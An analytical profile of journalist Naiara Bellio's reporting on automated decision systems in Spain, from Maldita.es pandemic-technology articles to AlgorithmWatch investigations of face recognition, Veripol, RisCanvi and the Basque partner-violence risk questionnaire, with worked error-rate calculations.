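# Naiara Bellio: Career and Reporting on Automated Decisions, from Maldita.es to AlgorithmWatch

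## Training, news agency work and the technology desk at Maldita.es

Naiara Bellio is a Spanish journalist who reports on privacy, digital rights and automated decision-making, the use of software to make or shape decisions about people. The software can be a machine-learning model or a questionnaire scored with a points table. She is a reporter at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich. Before that she ran the technology section of Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, where she worked mostly on how phones, websites and pandemic apps handle people's data.

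### Posts before AlgorithmWatch

According to her AlgorithmWatch staff page, Bellio worked for Agencia EFE, Spain's state-owned news agency, in Madrid and Argentina, and for the online newspaper elDiario.es. She also coordinated the technology section at Maldita.es. Dataharvest, a European conference for investigative journalists, published a shorter version of this biography in 2024. Her public biographies don't mention a degree, a place of study or dates for any of these posts, and the order of the EFE and elDiario.es jobs is unclear.

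The firmest dates for Bellio's time at the Maldita.es technology desk come from a prize, which places her there in 2020. The Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, gives a yearly award for journalism and outreach that explain data protection to the public. According to its report on the 2020 awards, *Memoria de ejecución del Plan Estratégico de Subvenciones*, "Naiara Bellio López-Molina and Maldita.es" jointly entered the section's work that year and won the runner-up prize of €1,500. The main prize went to a report on Spanish public television. The agency decided the awards on December 22, 2020, announced them on January 28, 2021 and presented the trophies that April. Six candidates entered the category, and the prize rewards clear explanation more than investigation. Bellio's first stories for AlgorithmWatch also date from 2020 and 2021. It is less clear when she left Maldita.es. An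 undated speaker page from the world association of news publishers, WAN-IFRA's *Patricia Ruiz Guevara*, names a different coordinator.

### How the technology desk works

Maldita.es has separate desks for viral hoaxes (Maldito Bulo), science (Maldita Ciencia) and technology (Maldita Tecnología, Bellio's section). In a prize entry, *Acercando el impacto de la tecnología y el uso de datos personales* (2022), Maldita.es described the technology section's job as analysing the social impact of technology and teaching digital literacy and data protection. From February 2021 the foundation also ran a live programme on the streaming site Twitch that covered technology among other subjects. The programme had more than 16,000 followers by late 2022.

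Most of the articles begin with a reader's question. The desk takes it to specialists, including readers who have offered their professional knowledge (which Maldita.es calls "superpowers"), checks the answer against the law and ends the article with something the reader can do. The 2020 prize entry collects these articles without bylines, and they use "we" throughout, so it is safer to treat them as the work of a desk she represented than as pieces she wrote alone.

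Bellio's *¿De qué me sirve pagar usando la cara o la mano?* (2020) examines what people gain by paying with their face or hand. Amazon had announced palm payments for some American shops, and a Madrid project for paying bus fares by face was on hold. The desk wrote that a palm or face is harder to steal than a bank card, but that a bank can replace a card, while people can't replace their face or hand if their biometric data leak. Customers also have to trust the company to use the data only for payment.

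Other questions were closer to ordinary fact-checking, such as whether companies could be getting people's phone numbers from the electoral roll. The desk answered that they could not, because the roll contains no phone numbers, and that a company using it for marketing would face a fine. The suspicion had some precedent, since in 2011 the Spanish press reported on a man who had been selling the details of about 35 million voters for little more than €200. The desk explained that nuisance callers were more likely to get numbers from a data broker, a firm that collects personal data from public records, purchases and web browsing and sells it.

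A guide from August 2020 comes closest to Bellio's later subject. It explains the right of access, under which anyone in the European Union can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them. If the company profiles people or uses an algorithm to make decisions about them, its reply must also explain the logic and rules it applies. The desk gave a bank's refusal of a loan as an example of a decision the right should help people understand, and included a template letter for readers to send.

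### Fever cameras and the two kinds of error

In May 2020, as Spain was easing its pandemic lockdown, shops and employers were considering thermal cameras to measure the temperature of everyone at the door. Bellio's desk asked whether the cameras could do this and what would happen to the data.

The Spanish Society for Microbiology told the desk that fever is a symptom of many illnesses, so a camera would stop people who did not have Covid. It would also miss infected people who had no symptoms yet or never developed any. The World Health Organization had already warned that some infected people take between two and ten days to run a fever, and others hide one with medicine.

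Any system that sorts people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case it flags although the thing it looks for is absent, and a false negative is a case it misses although the thing is present. In an invented example, a shop uses a temperature camera to keep out infected customers. Of the 1,000 people who come in a day, 10 are infected, and 4 of those have a fever. Another 20 people have a high temperature for some unrelated reason. The camera flags 24 people, of whom 20 are false positives and are sent home needlessly. The 6 infected people without a fever are false negatives and walk in. Five out of six alarms are therefore wrong, even though the camera has measured every temperature correctly.

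Lowering the temperature threshold catches more people with a mild fever but also turns away more healthy customers, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold can detect infected people whose temperature is normal. The desk reported that there was no guideline on what temperature shops should use, so owners had to choose one without medical training. The Health Ministry confirmed to the desk that it had not recommended the checks to shops.

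A shop can't rely on a customer's consent to the measurement if the alternative is staying outside, because European data protection law requires consent to be free, and the AEPD took the same view. The desk returned to the issue in July, when the Madrid region ordered nightlife venues to record customers' names and phone numbers and keep them for 28 days. The order relied on customers' consent but also made it a condition of entry. A lawyer the desk consulted said this condition automatically invalidated the consent. Health authorities could perhaps justify collecting the data on grounds of public interest, but a nightclub couldn't use those grounds itself.

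### Two apps in the Canary Islands

The best reporting in the prize entry is probably a May 23, 2020 article on the Canary Islands, where two pandemic apps were about to be tested. With the first, a contact-tracing app, phones would exchange anonymous signals over Bluetooth and each would keep its own record of the others nearby. Patients who tested positive would enter a code from their doctor, and the app would warn the phones on the record. The desk stressed how much this depended on patients entering the code and on people who received a warning choosing to quarantine.

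The second app, Hi+Card, was a "digital health passport" meant to show that a traveller was free of the virus. The regional government had announced it on May 8, and many news outlets had repeated that the first Covid-safe flight would land in the islands in July. Bellio's desk checked that claim with the organisations it depended on. The Health Ministry, which would have had to order the regional health services to supply the medical data, said it had no information about the project. One of the two developers, the Air Institute, said it had not yet contacted the ministry. The World Tourism Organization, supposedly behind the project, did not answer several emails. The regional tourism department conceded that nobody knew whether recovered patients were immune and described the plan as mainly a gesture to restore confidence. The president of the Spanish Society for Immunology said too little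 time had passed to know how long immunity might last.

The widely reported safety measure had no confirmed data source and no agreed medical basis. The desk established this by asking who would run the system, what data it would use and who had approved it, without needing to inspect any code. Much of the later journalism on automated decisions works the same way.

The contact-tracing test did go ahead, and the results looked good. AlgorithmWatch's *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) cites government figures for the month-long trial, which ended on July 31. The app found an average of 6.4 contacts for each simulated infection, while human tracers found 3.5. These figures don't show how many of those contacts would really have been at risk of infection, and a system that flagged too many people would score well too. The outbreak was also staged, so nobody had to miss two weeks of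 work because of an alert from the app.

### Watching students at home

Another article from May 2020 ranked five ways Spanish universities were holding remote exams by how closely they monitored students. Among the least intrusive was that of the law faculty at the Autonomous University of Madrid, which used its normal teaching platform with no special controls. An engineering lecturer at the University of the Basque Country gave students different figures to work with depending on the letter on their identity card, to make copying risky. Other universities asked students to turn on a webcam or at least a microphone.

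The most extreme case was automated proctoring, software that supervises exams. The private Universidad Isabel I in Burgos used a program called Smowl, which stored a photograph of the student with an identity card and kept comparing it with the face in front of the camera. It also registered whether the student opened another program or browser tab, left the desk, spoke or had company in the room. The conference of Spanish university rectors had left face recognition out of its recommendations because of the legal difficulties, and the AEPD held that a university using it must offer students another way to sit the exam. The article doesn't include an error rate, such as how often the software mistook an innocent glance away from the screen for cheating. That would have been a natural question to ask, given what the desk had written about fever cameras a week earlier.

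Bellio's AlgorithmWatch biography credits her with "leading international research on surveillance and data protection" at Maldita.es, while the Dataharvest version has "privacy" in place of "surveillance". Neither biography names the project, its partners or a publication.

### AlgorithmWatch and the rules for automated decisions

AlgorithmWatch, her next employer, studies how automated systems affect people and campaigns for rules to govern those systems. It also publishes journalism by Bellio and other staff, and through a fellowship. Its *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship Stories* collects work by journalists, researchers and policy experts on subjects such as the websites that chatbots recommend to pregnant people. Fellows have also published in outlets including El País and netzpolitik. AlgorithmWatch therefore takes positions on the subjects it reports on. For example,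 after a year of monitoring Europe's pandemic technology, Chiusi (2021) concluded in AlgorithmWatch's *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report* that governments had too often adopted such systems with almost no transparency and no evidence that they worked.

AlgorithmWatch's *About the project*, which describes that monitoring work, calls automated decision-making systems "socio-technical". In practice, this means studying the software together with the people and institutions around it. The fever camera, for example, only produces a temperature, and the decision also depends on a threshold somebody chose and a guard who acts on the reading.

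Most public systems in Spain seem to have this mixed form. Calatayud (2020) found in *Automating Society Report 2020* that Spanish authorities had used automated decision-making for years, but that fully autonomous systems appeared to be rare, while procedures in which software supplies part of the decision were fairly common. Spanish law requires a public body to decide in advance which authority defines an automated action and, where necessary, is responsible for auditing its source code.

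The European Union has since passed its own law, the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It permits high-risk systems under conditions that include risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. These systems include many used in policing, border control, hiring and credit scoring, as well as software that looks for cheating in exams. A third group of systems is subject only to disclosure rules. Chatbot users, for example, must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, is largely free of obligations.

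The bans have applied since February 2, 2025. Under the original text, the rules for high-risk systems would apply from August 2, 2026 to the uses that the law lists, such as policing and exams, and from August 2, 2027 to AI inside products that already need safety approval. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and that Parliament and the member states negotiated in 2026, postpones these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

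## Early investigations of Spanish police, prison and station systems, 2020 to 2021

Bellio wrote three stories for AlgorithmWatch about automated systems in Spain, covering face recognition at a Madrid bus station, a police program for spotting false robbery reports and a prison tool that predicts reoffending. None is dated, but their contents suggest when she wrote them. In the bus station story, she describes a system that started in 2016 as four years old and mentions the pandemic's mask rules, so it dates from 2020, probably summer. The police story includes usage figures up to about October 2020. In the prison story, a researcher refers to the draft AI Act, published in April 2021. Bellio was probably still at Maldita.es when she wrote the first two, since she shared a prize for its technology desk's work in 2020. It is unclear whether she had left by the third.

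### Face recognition at Madrid's South bus station

Bellio reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Spain’s largest bus terminal deployed live face recognition four years ago* that software at Madrid's South bus station had been comparing visitors' faces with a database of suspects since 2016, and that few people in the building seemed to know. About 20 million travellers passed through the station in 2019.

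This is live face recognition. As cameras film passers-by, the software takes a snapshot of each face and looks for a similar one in a database. If it finds one, an alarm appears on a screen in the control room, and an operator decides whether to stop the person. Only nine of the station's 100 or so cameras feed the system, but they are at points such as the entrances, the exits and the tunnels to the metro.

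The program gives each match a score from 0 to 100, and the operators choose what score triggers an alarm. Laura Blanc, marketing chief at Herta Security, the Barcelona company behind the software, told Bellio that a score of 50 to 60 already indicates a confident match. As with the fever cameras, raising the threshold means stopping fewer innocent travellers but missing more of the listed suspects. The operators gave Bellio no error rates, but even a small one would matter with twenty million travellers a year, or about 55,000 a day. If the software wrongly matched one traveller in 1,000, for example, the control room would get 55 false alarms a day. At one in 10,000, it would get five or six.

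The database has two sources. The police supply details of people with outstanding warrants, a procedure reserved for dangerous criminals and terrorists. Company security staff at the station also add faces that will trigger an alarm, apparently with no outside check. If the cameras record somebody stealing, that person can go into the database before any judge has looked at the case. A source with detailed knowledge of the operation told Bellio that the police sometimes asked for information about the people on this private list.

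The source also described a more sympathetic use. A mother reported that her daughter had run away, perhaps to catch a bus, and security staff searched that morning's recordings for the girl's face. They expected to see her at around 11 am, but the software found her in footage from 9:10. The staff saw which bus she had taken, and the police stopped it. The system's operators said they could never have done this by watching the recordings themselves. The story is undated and nobody independent confirmed it, but it supports using the software better than the crime figures do.

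Herta claimed in a 2019 report that incidents at the station had fallen by 75%. The other supplier, Axis Communications, which installed the hardware, claimed a fall from five a day to five a month, or about 97%. The station had also changed its layout, improved its lighting and opened a new control room between 2014 and 2016, and any of these could have reduced theft. Blanc argued that the cameras work as a deterrent even when they catch no one. Bellio's visit to the station casts some doubt on this, because a jeweller who had owned a shop there since 2014 had never heard of the system, although regular thieves may have known more about it.

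Besides the visit, Bellio relied on Blanc, Herta's report, a data protection lawyer and the unnamed source. She called the station almost every day for twelve days and sent four emails before an operator rang her during his holidays to say that the station would not disclose any information. The station's reason was that the system counted as "critical infrastructure", although its former security chief had praised the system in a recorded interview for Herta. Bellio could not get an audit or any data on how well the software worked when people wore masks, and her story has no figures for the size of the database or the number of people wrongly stopped.

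The AEPD told her it knew of no complaints about the station. A few weeks before her story, the supermarket chain Mercadona had announced live face recognition in 40 shops, and the agency had announced an inquiry. The main difference between the two cases may be that Mercadona told the public about its system.

### Veripol and the false robbery reports

Veripol is a program that Spain's National Police introduced in October 2018 to estimate whether a complaint of robbery, pickpocketing or purse-snatching is invented, for example by someone who wants insurance money for a phone. Bellio reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* that the Interior Ministry wanted to apply Veripol to reports of more types of crime and give it to the Civil Guard, Spain's other national force.

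A police officer with a doctorate in mathematics and three researchers developed VeriPol using 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, 534 labelled true and 588 false. *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI*, published by the Madrid investigative newsroom Civio, explains that the program discards very rare and very common words, then uses statistical regression to find which of the rest go with true and false complaints. The words "lawyer", "insurance" and "barely" make the program more likely to classify a report as false, while mentions of a bus or a number plate make it more likely to classify the report as true. One officer told Bellio that a single mention of a pocketknife could tip the result towards "true".

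All of this depends on how the reports were labelled. According to Bellio, a single officer experienced in interrogation and lie detection classified them all over two years. Scientific American's account is more reassuring: police had closed every case because a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed to lying. Both accounts could be true if the officer was reviewing closed cases. If he relied mostly on his own judgement, Veripol was trained to predict which reports he would consider false.

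The developers reported that Veripol mislabelled 5 of every 100 true complaints and 11 of every 100 false ones in the training data. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how many complaints are false. According to official statistics for 2015, one robbery report in 25 was false. The developers believed the real share was much higher, partly because about four in five robberies remain unsolved, and pointed to the police department that was best at exposing false reports, where 57% were false. Bellio called this reasoning questionable. At the reported error rates, if 570 of 1,000 complaints are false, Veripol flags about 529, including about 22 true ones. If only 40 are false, it flags about 84, including 48 true ones.

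The ministry told Bellio that Veripol had processed about 84,000 complaints since its launch, including 49,702 in 2019. Of the 2019 complaints, 2,338 (4.7%) led to a case for simulating a crime. These figures don't measure the program's accuracy, because the police also used other evidence and, according to a ministry source, recorded a complaint as false only once the complainant admitted it. The developers' 2017 field test in Malaga and Murcia has a similar weakness. Complainants confessed in about 84% of the cases that Veripol had flagged, but officers who had seen the flag may have questioned them harder.

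Bellio's best material came from police officers, who explained that Veripol checks their wording, rather than the complainant's, for signs of lying. "We never do a strict transcription," one told her. Officers write what they have understood in their own words, starting most sentences with "that", and part of the Veripol training teaches them to write in a way the software can process. Her interviewees belonged to a police union and an association that was at odds with the government on some issues, so they may not have been typical. They said that many colleagues had no proper training and that few used the program much.

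Later figures support them. Veripol handled only 3,762 complaints in 2022, and the police stopped using it on October 21, 2024. Civio, not Bellio, revealed this in March 2025, and AlgorithmWatch republished an edited version as *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports*. The ministry said the police stopped using Veripol because its results were not valid in court. A few weeks earlier, a University of Valencia report had criticised the program's small training sample, the 57% assumption and the use of text that officers had written. The report was probably *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, which the legal scholar Lucía Martínez Garay coordinated. The ministry has not said whether it influenced the decision.

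Civio took its figures for 2018 to 2020 from Bellio's story. It had asked the ministry for Veripol's technical specifications in February 2023. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to supply them, but Civio received links to press releases. The ministry later also refused to release usage data. By then, Bellio's figures from 2020 were among the few available outside the government.

### RisCanvi and the risk of reoffending

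RisCanvi ("risk change" in Catalan) is a risk assessment tool, a program that uses facts about a person to score the chance of a future harm. Catalan prisons have used it since 2009 to inform decisions on parole, short leave and transfers. By November 2021 they had used it to assess 37,897 inmates, according to El Periódico's *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir* (2021).

Bellio's AlgorithmWatch article *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explained how the program works. Staff are supposed to interview each inmate every six months and enter the answers, and RisCanvi returns a low, medium or high risk for five outcomes: reoffending in general, violent reoffending, self-harm, violence in prison and breaking the terms of leave. Every inmate gets a 10-item version, and those who score high, committed a violent crime or worry the staff get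 a 43-item one. Both versions also use four fixed variables: age, gender, nationality (Spanish or foreign) and whether the person has been convicted or is awaiting trial. A prison psychologist told Bellio that the cut-off points between risk levels differ by age, gender and nationality. Two inmates with the same answers can therefore get different risk levels because one is foreign.

About 100 staff members called validators can overrule the result. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, told Bellio that the tool guides the decision without determining it. He also said validators agree with it in at least 95% of cases. That figure alone can't show whether they agree because the tool is good or because overruling it takes effort and courage.

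#### Reading the error rates

The only public data on accuracy came from an official report on reoffending in 2014. According to the report, the tool had flagged 77% of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and had left 57% of those who did not reoffend unflagged (its specificity).

To work out what a flag means, one also needs the reoffending rate. Bellio didn't give it, but it can be inferred from the other figures, because she also reported that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. If p is the rate, then 0.43(1 − p) ÷ [0.77p + 0.43(1 − p)] = 0.82, which makes p about 11%. For 1,000 inmates that gives:

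| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (medium or high risk) | 85 | 383 | 468 |
| Not flagged (low risk) | 25 | 507 | 532 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Of the 468 flags, 383 (82%) are wrong. The tool catches most reoffenders, but wrong flags outnumber correct ones because it also flags 43% of the people who don't reoffend, and there are eight times as many of them. The official data, reprinted in Martínez Garay's *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia* (2016), confirm the inferred rate. Of 648 released inmates, 70 (10.8%) committed a new violent offence, and the tool had flagged 301 people, 54 of them correctly.

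Bellio's article gets two of these terms wrong. She wrote that a sensitivity of 77% means that 77 of 100 inmates considered medium or high risk reoffended. It means that the tool had flagged 77 of every 100 inmates who reoffended. Only about 18 of every 100 inmates it flagged went on to reoffend. She also called the 82% a "false-positive rate", which normally means the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, in this case 43%. The 82% figure is correct as the share of flagged inmates who did not reoffend. The first mistake may come from the official report, which Martínez Garay had criticised for blurring the same distinction.

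The tool does distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people to some extent. In the same data, 26% of the high-risk group reoffended violently, compared with 5% of the low-risk group. This difference is useful for deciding who should get a place on a treatment programme. It is a much weaker reason to keep someone in prison, since nearly three in four of the high-risk group did not reoffend violently.

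#### The defence and the two audits

Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona who had studied RisCanvi, told Bellio that it was "as good or as bad" as similar tools abroad and that he had not found it inaccurate or biased. He complained that nobody had assessed its impact before its introduction. The psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of its main creators, also said that it predicted about as well as other systems. He added that staff use their judgement to avoid bias and would assess an illiterate Afghan inmate differently from one who was an engineer, whatever the program's result. Much use of such judgement is hard to reconcile with 95% agreement.

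Bellio could not test the claim about bias. Camps told her that there were no statistics on the tool's performance for women or foreigners and that no outsider had ever audited it. The public figures also predated an update that changed the cut-off points.

Two audits followed in 2024 and reached very different conclusions. The Catalan government commissioned the first, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), and supplied internal data. The auditors found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the 43-item version, though the short version made more errors in predicting whether foreigners would reoffend. They measured how well the tool ranks people using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random scoring would give 0.5. The 43-item version got 0.68 for violent reoffending, close to the 0.7 the auditors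 cite for COMPAS, a disputed American tool.

The Dribia auditors also found that the 43-item version rated only 28% of violent reoffenders as high risk, along with 10% of the other inmates. The 28% is much lower than the old 77% partly because it leaves out reoffenders rated medium risk. If only high risk is counted, the 2014 figures are 49% and 17%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the tool seems to have become less likely to raise a false alarm and more likely to miss a reoffender. The psychologist had told Bellio that the update was meant to reduce false positives. The software had no documentation, and any change to it depended on one consultant at an outside supplier.

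The consultancy Eticas carried out the second audit with the human rights group Irídia and without access to internal data. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* combines an analysis of public data with interviews with inmates and professionals. The auditors concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair, that inmates often didn't know about their scores and that staff changed fewer than 5% of results. In an interview with Desmarais for *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, Andrés Pueyo replied that the data came from people released in 2015 and that the algorithm had changed a lot since then.

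He has a point about the statistics, and Dribia's audit is the better evidence on accuracy and bias. But Dribia's auditors checked only the algorithm's output, so the Eticas interviews are more useful for understanding how people use the tool. The figure of under 5% also matches what Camps had told Bellio. Camps had offered it as reassurance, while Eticas treated it as a sign that human oversight was missing.

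#### Where the tool stands now

RisCanvi is still in use. The Catalan justice department planned to recalibrate it in 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), but it is unclear whether that happened.

The newest evaluation of the tool, which Castillo co-wrote, is less favourable than he was in 2021. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested the current model on 1,881 people released in 2019. It missed 84.3% of those who reoffended and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. It was right in 71.5% of cases, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been almost as accurate, since about 71% of the group never did. The simpler scoring method they propose misses 31% of reoffenders but wrongly flags 28% of the others, a serious drawback for the inmates concerned.

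Singh and Castillo also cite reports that staff sometimes lowered a high score and gave reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose parole. If these reports are accurate, the program's score can still be used against a prisoner after staff overrule it, and the assurance Camps gave Bellio was too simple.

### The BOSCO ruling

Bellio depended on what officials, companies and unnamed sources chose to tell her. Since then, a case about electricity bills has made Spanish transparency law more favourable to journalists. The case concerned BOSCO, a program that the government released to power companies in 2017 to determine which customers qualify for financial aid. According to Calatayud, Civio began examining it after many reports that it was not working properly.

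Civio then fought for seven years to see the source code. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release it. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that the court treated algorithmic transparency as essential to democratic government and rejected blanket exemptions for national security or intellectual property.

The ruling would probably have been of limited use for Bellio's three stories, because source code doesn't contain error rates and a private company runs the bus station. RisCanvi is the most obvious candidate for a code request, and Dribia's auditors had already advised the Catalan government to publish its code. Public bodies may also resist such requests. In August 2026 Civio was preparing new ones, including for algorithms used in social security and public employment services, and planned to take two or three refusals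 to court.

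## Gender-violence risk scores and closed bank accounts, 2023 to 2025

Bellio was a fellow at AlgorithmWatch before she joined its staff. On January 4, 2023, AlgorithmWatch announced its first fellows in algorithmic accountability reporting, which is journalism about how automated systems work, who is responsible for them and whom they affect. It had chosen six fellows from more than 100 applicants. AlgorithmWatch wrote in the announcement that Bellio had coordinated the Maldita.es technology section for three years and would now investigate how authorities use automated systems, especially in Spain. She had evidently left Maldita.es by then.

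Her public biographies don't say when she moved from the fellowship to the staff. Netzwerk Recherche's speaker page for a June 2023 journalism conference still describes Pierluigi Bizzini, another of the six, as a fellow. By May 2024, Dataharvest was introducing Bellio as an AlgorithmWatch reporter. She probably joined the staff between those dates, which would mean she wrote her April 2023 story about the Basque police as a fellow.

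### The Basque questionnaire on partner violence

When a woman in the Basque Country reports a violent partner, the regional police, the Ertzaintza, score the case with a questionnaire called EPV-R. The Spanish initials refer to a revised scale for predicting serious violence against a partner. Bellio explained in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that EPV-R is much less well known than VioGén, the Spanish system for the same purpose. The Ertzaintza began using the original version, EPV, in January 2007. *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja* (Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues, 2010) presented the revised version.

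EPV-R has 20 questions and a maximum score of 48. Some questions are worth one point, and those that predict severe violence better are worth up to three. Officers must ask at least 12, including six of the more heavily weighted ones. Oskar Fernández, the chief inspector who developed the police platform for these cases, told Bellio that more than 24 points means a severe risk, more than 18 a high risk and more than 10 a medium risk, while a score below 9 is low. (As printed, these bands leave out 9 and 10.)

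The police use the result to decide how to protect the woman, without waiting for a judge. Officers can raise the risk level but never lower it. Fernández said they normally raise it, but the Ertzaintza doesn't record how often.

#### One point for a different culture

The first question is whether the victim or the suspect is foreign. Fernández told Bellio that "foreign" means from a culture "other than the Western one", so a French person would not count. Officers seem to have no list of countries and must decide for themselves.

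The question is worth only one point, but that can change the risk level. Suppose two women report identical violence and the other answers add up to 18 in both cases. One woman's partner is French, so her score stays at 18 and her risk is medium. The other woman's partner is Moroccan, so the officer adds a point, which brings her score to 19 and her risk to high.

Because of the extra point, the second woman can expect more protection than the first, although both have suffered the same violence. The point also puts the second man at a disadvantage relative to the first, because the police send the result to the judge, who may be considering a restraining order. If the second man came from Ecuador, his risk level could depend on whether the officer thought of Ecuador as Western.

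The written instructions are clearer than the practice Fernández described. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) includes a translation of the user guide. A person counts as foreign in the guide if they come from a foreign country or are a national of one, so the Frenchman gets the point too.

The question has some statistical basis. In the developers' data, foreign men accounted for 35.7% of the severe cases and 25.9% of the others, so about 31% of foreign men's cases were severe, compared with 22% of Spanish men's. But Valdivia and colleagues point out that weapons, intentional injuries, danger of death and jealousy distinguished severe cases better. Bellio cited a different figure, that foreigners commit one in five sexual offences. That figure has little bearing on the question because it covers another type of crime and doesn't compare the severity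 of cases.

Officers' opinions can matter even more on the question about "very intense jealousy", which is worth up to three points. In the developers' data, officers saw such jealousy in 76.6% of the severe cases and 55.9% of the others. Fernández told Bellio that jealousy is sometimes so obvious that you don't need to be a psychologist to notice it. That is surely true of some cases, but two officers would disagree about the difficult ones.

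#### An error rate from the original version

Bellio wrote that EPV-R had rated 53% of high-risk cases as low risk. Her source was the 2022 preprint by the computer scientist Valdivia, the legal scholar Hyde-Vaamonde and the Basque judge García Marcos. They reanalysed results that the questionnaire's developers had published in 2009 for the original EPV, and did not test the questionnaire on new cases. The original EPV had 20 yes-or-no questions worth one point each, and a score of 10 or more counted as high risk.

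The data covered 1,081 men whose partners or former partners had reported them between October 2005 and August 2006. Police officers had classified 269 of the cases as severe and 812 as less severe. The number of severe cases that the questionnaire caught depended on the score that counted as high risk:

| High risk starts at | Severe cases caught (of 269) | Severe cases missed | Less severe cases flagged (of 812) |
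|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 224 | 45 | 444 |
| 8 points | about 175 | about 94 | about 284 |
| 10 points | 129 | 140 | 151 |
| 12 points | about 78 | about 191 | about 49 |

With a cutoff of 10 points, EPV missed 140 severe cases, or 52%, so Bellio's 53% is slightly too high. Her more serious mistake was describing all of these cases as rated low. On the original scale, scores from 5 to 9 were moderate, and only 45 severe cases scored below 6, so at least 95 of the 140 must have been rated moderate. She also didn't explain that the cutoff of 10 belonged to a 20-point scale. Readers could easily have misunderstood it, because she had just described a 48-point scale on which 10 is roughly where medium risk begins.

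The cases counted as "severe" were those in which the police already considered the violence severe when they filled in the questionnaire. Nobody followed the men to see which of them attacked again, so the 52% isn't a failed prediction in the usual sense. The developers had also used the same cases to choose the 20 questions from a list of 58, which usually makes a tool look better than it will be on new cases.

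Valdivia and colleagues argued for a lower cutoff, because missing a dangerous man is worse than overestimating a less dangerous one. They mentioned 6 points as a possible cutoff, which would have caught 83% of the severe cases but required the police to treat 668 of the 1,081 cases as high risk. With so many women in the top group, the score would do little to help the police decide whom to protect first.

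*AI & Society* published the final version of the study (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) in July 2024. *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025), a reply in the same journal, objected that the results came from a pilot version of the tool, not from the 2010 revision or the system the police have used since May 2013. It added that the study ignored the current cutoffs and question weights and relied on one judge's opinion, although research has generally found such tools more accurate than personal judgement.

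The objection about the pilot version is correct, and it also applies to Bellio's story. The preprint itself had noted that the 2010 revision came without classification results. The 52% is therefore weak evidence of how often EPV-R is wrong today, though the objection doesn't show that EPV-R is any better. The two sides are closer on values than the title of the reply suggests. The reply defends the tool partly by arguing that a restraining order is temporary while a death is not. Valdivia and colleagues gave much the same reason for wanting a lower cutoff. Both sides also want better training for judges.

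#### The score in court

The judge in the study, Julián García, spent 14 years as an examining judge in the Basque Country. He told Bellio about a woman who already had a record of protection orders. Her partner watched her home from a bench and rang the bell at night, and she and her daughter needed mental health treatment. EPV-R rated the risk as low, but García considered it high and granted an order.

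The tool's third question covers recent harassment and broken restraining orders, so the published study's claim that the tool did not take the stalking into account seems too strong. More likely, this question can add only a few points, and a case without weapons, injuries or death threats scores low on most of the others.

García received the result with little explanation of how the police had reached it. If officers leave questions unanswered, EPV-R fills the gaps with averaged scores, and the judge cannot tell that it has done so. Defence lawyers can also cite a low score to argue against protection. García told Bellio that judges on duty sometimes have to decide within an hour.

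It is hard to know how much the score influences judges. Ujue Agudo, a psychologist who studies how people respond to automated advice, told Bellio about an experiment with a system like RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Wrong advice made participants doubt themselves and eventually change their judgement, though they did not follow it blindly. García's decision shows that a judge can ignore the score, but he had enough evidence of his own to do so.

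#### The claim that no protected woman has died

Fernández called the tool a success because no victim under Ertzaintza protection had been murdered since 2011. Bellio compared this with figures from Emakunde, the Basque Institute for Women, which show that men killed 47 women in gender-violence cases between 2002 and 2020, 20 of them since 2011. The figures don't show which women had police protection, so they can't confirm or disprove the claim.

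Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence for the questionnaire because it covers only the women the police chose to protect. The claim would still be true if partners killed women who had scored too low to get protection or had never gone to the police. A better test would be to check how many of the 20 had reported their partners and what scores they had received.

The total number of killings fell from three a year in the nine years to 2010 (27 in all) to two a year in the following ten (20 in all). With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference. The timing doesn't fit especially well either, since the police had been using the original questionnaire since 2007.

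### Two hundred failed exams

In AlgorithmWatch's *200 students failed their exams*, Bellio returned to a subject from her time at Maldita.es. The story is undated, but its place in the site's archive suggests 2023. Around 200 students at the International University of La Rioja (UNIR), a Spanish distance-learning university, had reportedly failed online exams that May. The university supervised the exams with Smowl, a program Maldita.es had covered in 2020.

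Students had to use two cameras, one facing them and another, usually a phone, showing their hands, desk and screen from the side. If Smowl detected a problem before the exam, a button turned red and the student was not supposed to start. If it detected one during the exam, the student could get a zero. A student called Itsasne saw a red light and rang technical support, who told her it would not affect her grade, but she got a zero.

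The university's vice-chancellor for students said that staff and teachers examine the evidence and decide who passes. Itsasne, however, said her teachers told her that the recordings looked fine but that they couldn't simply pass her. Bellio also found that the university had changed its instructions for placing the second camera, although an internal statement said it had changed nothing.

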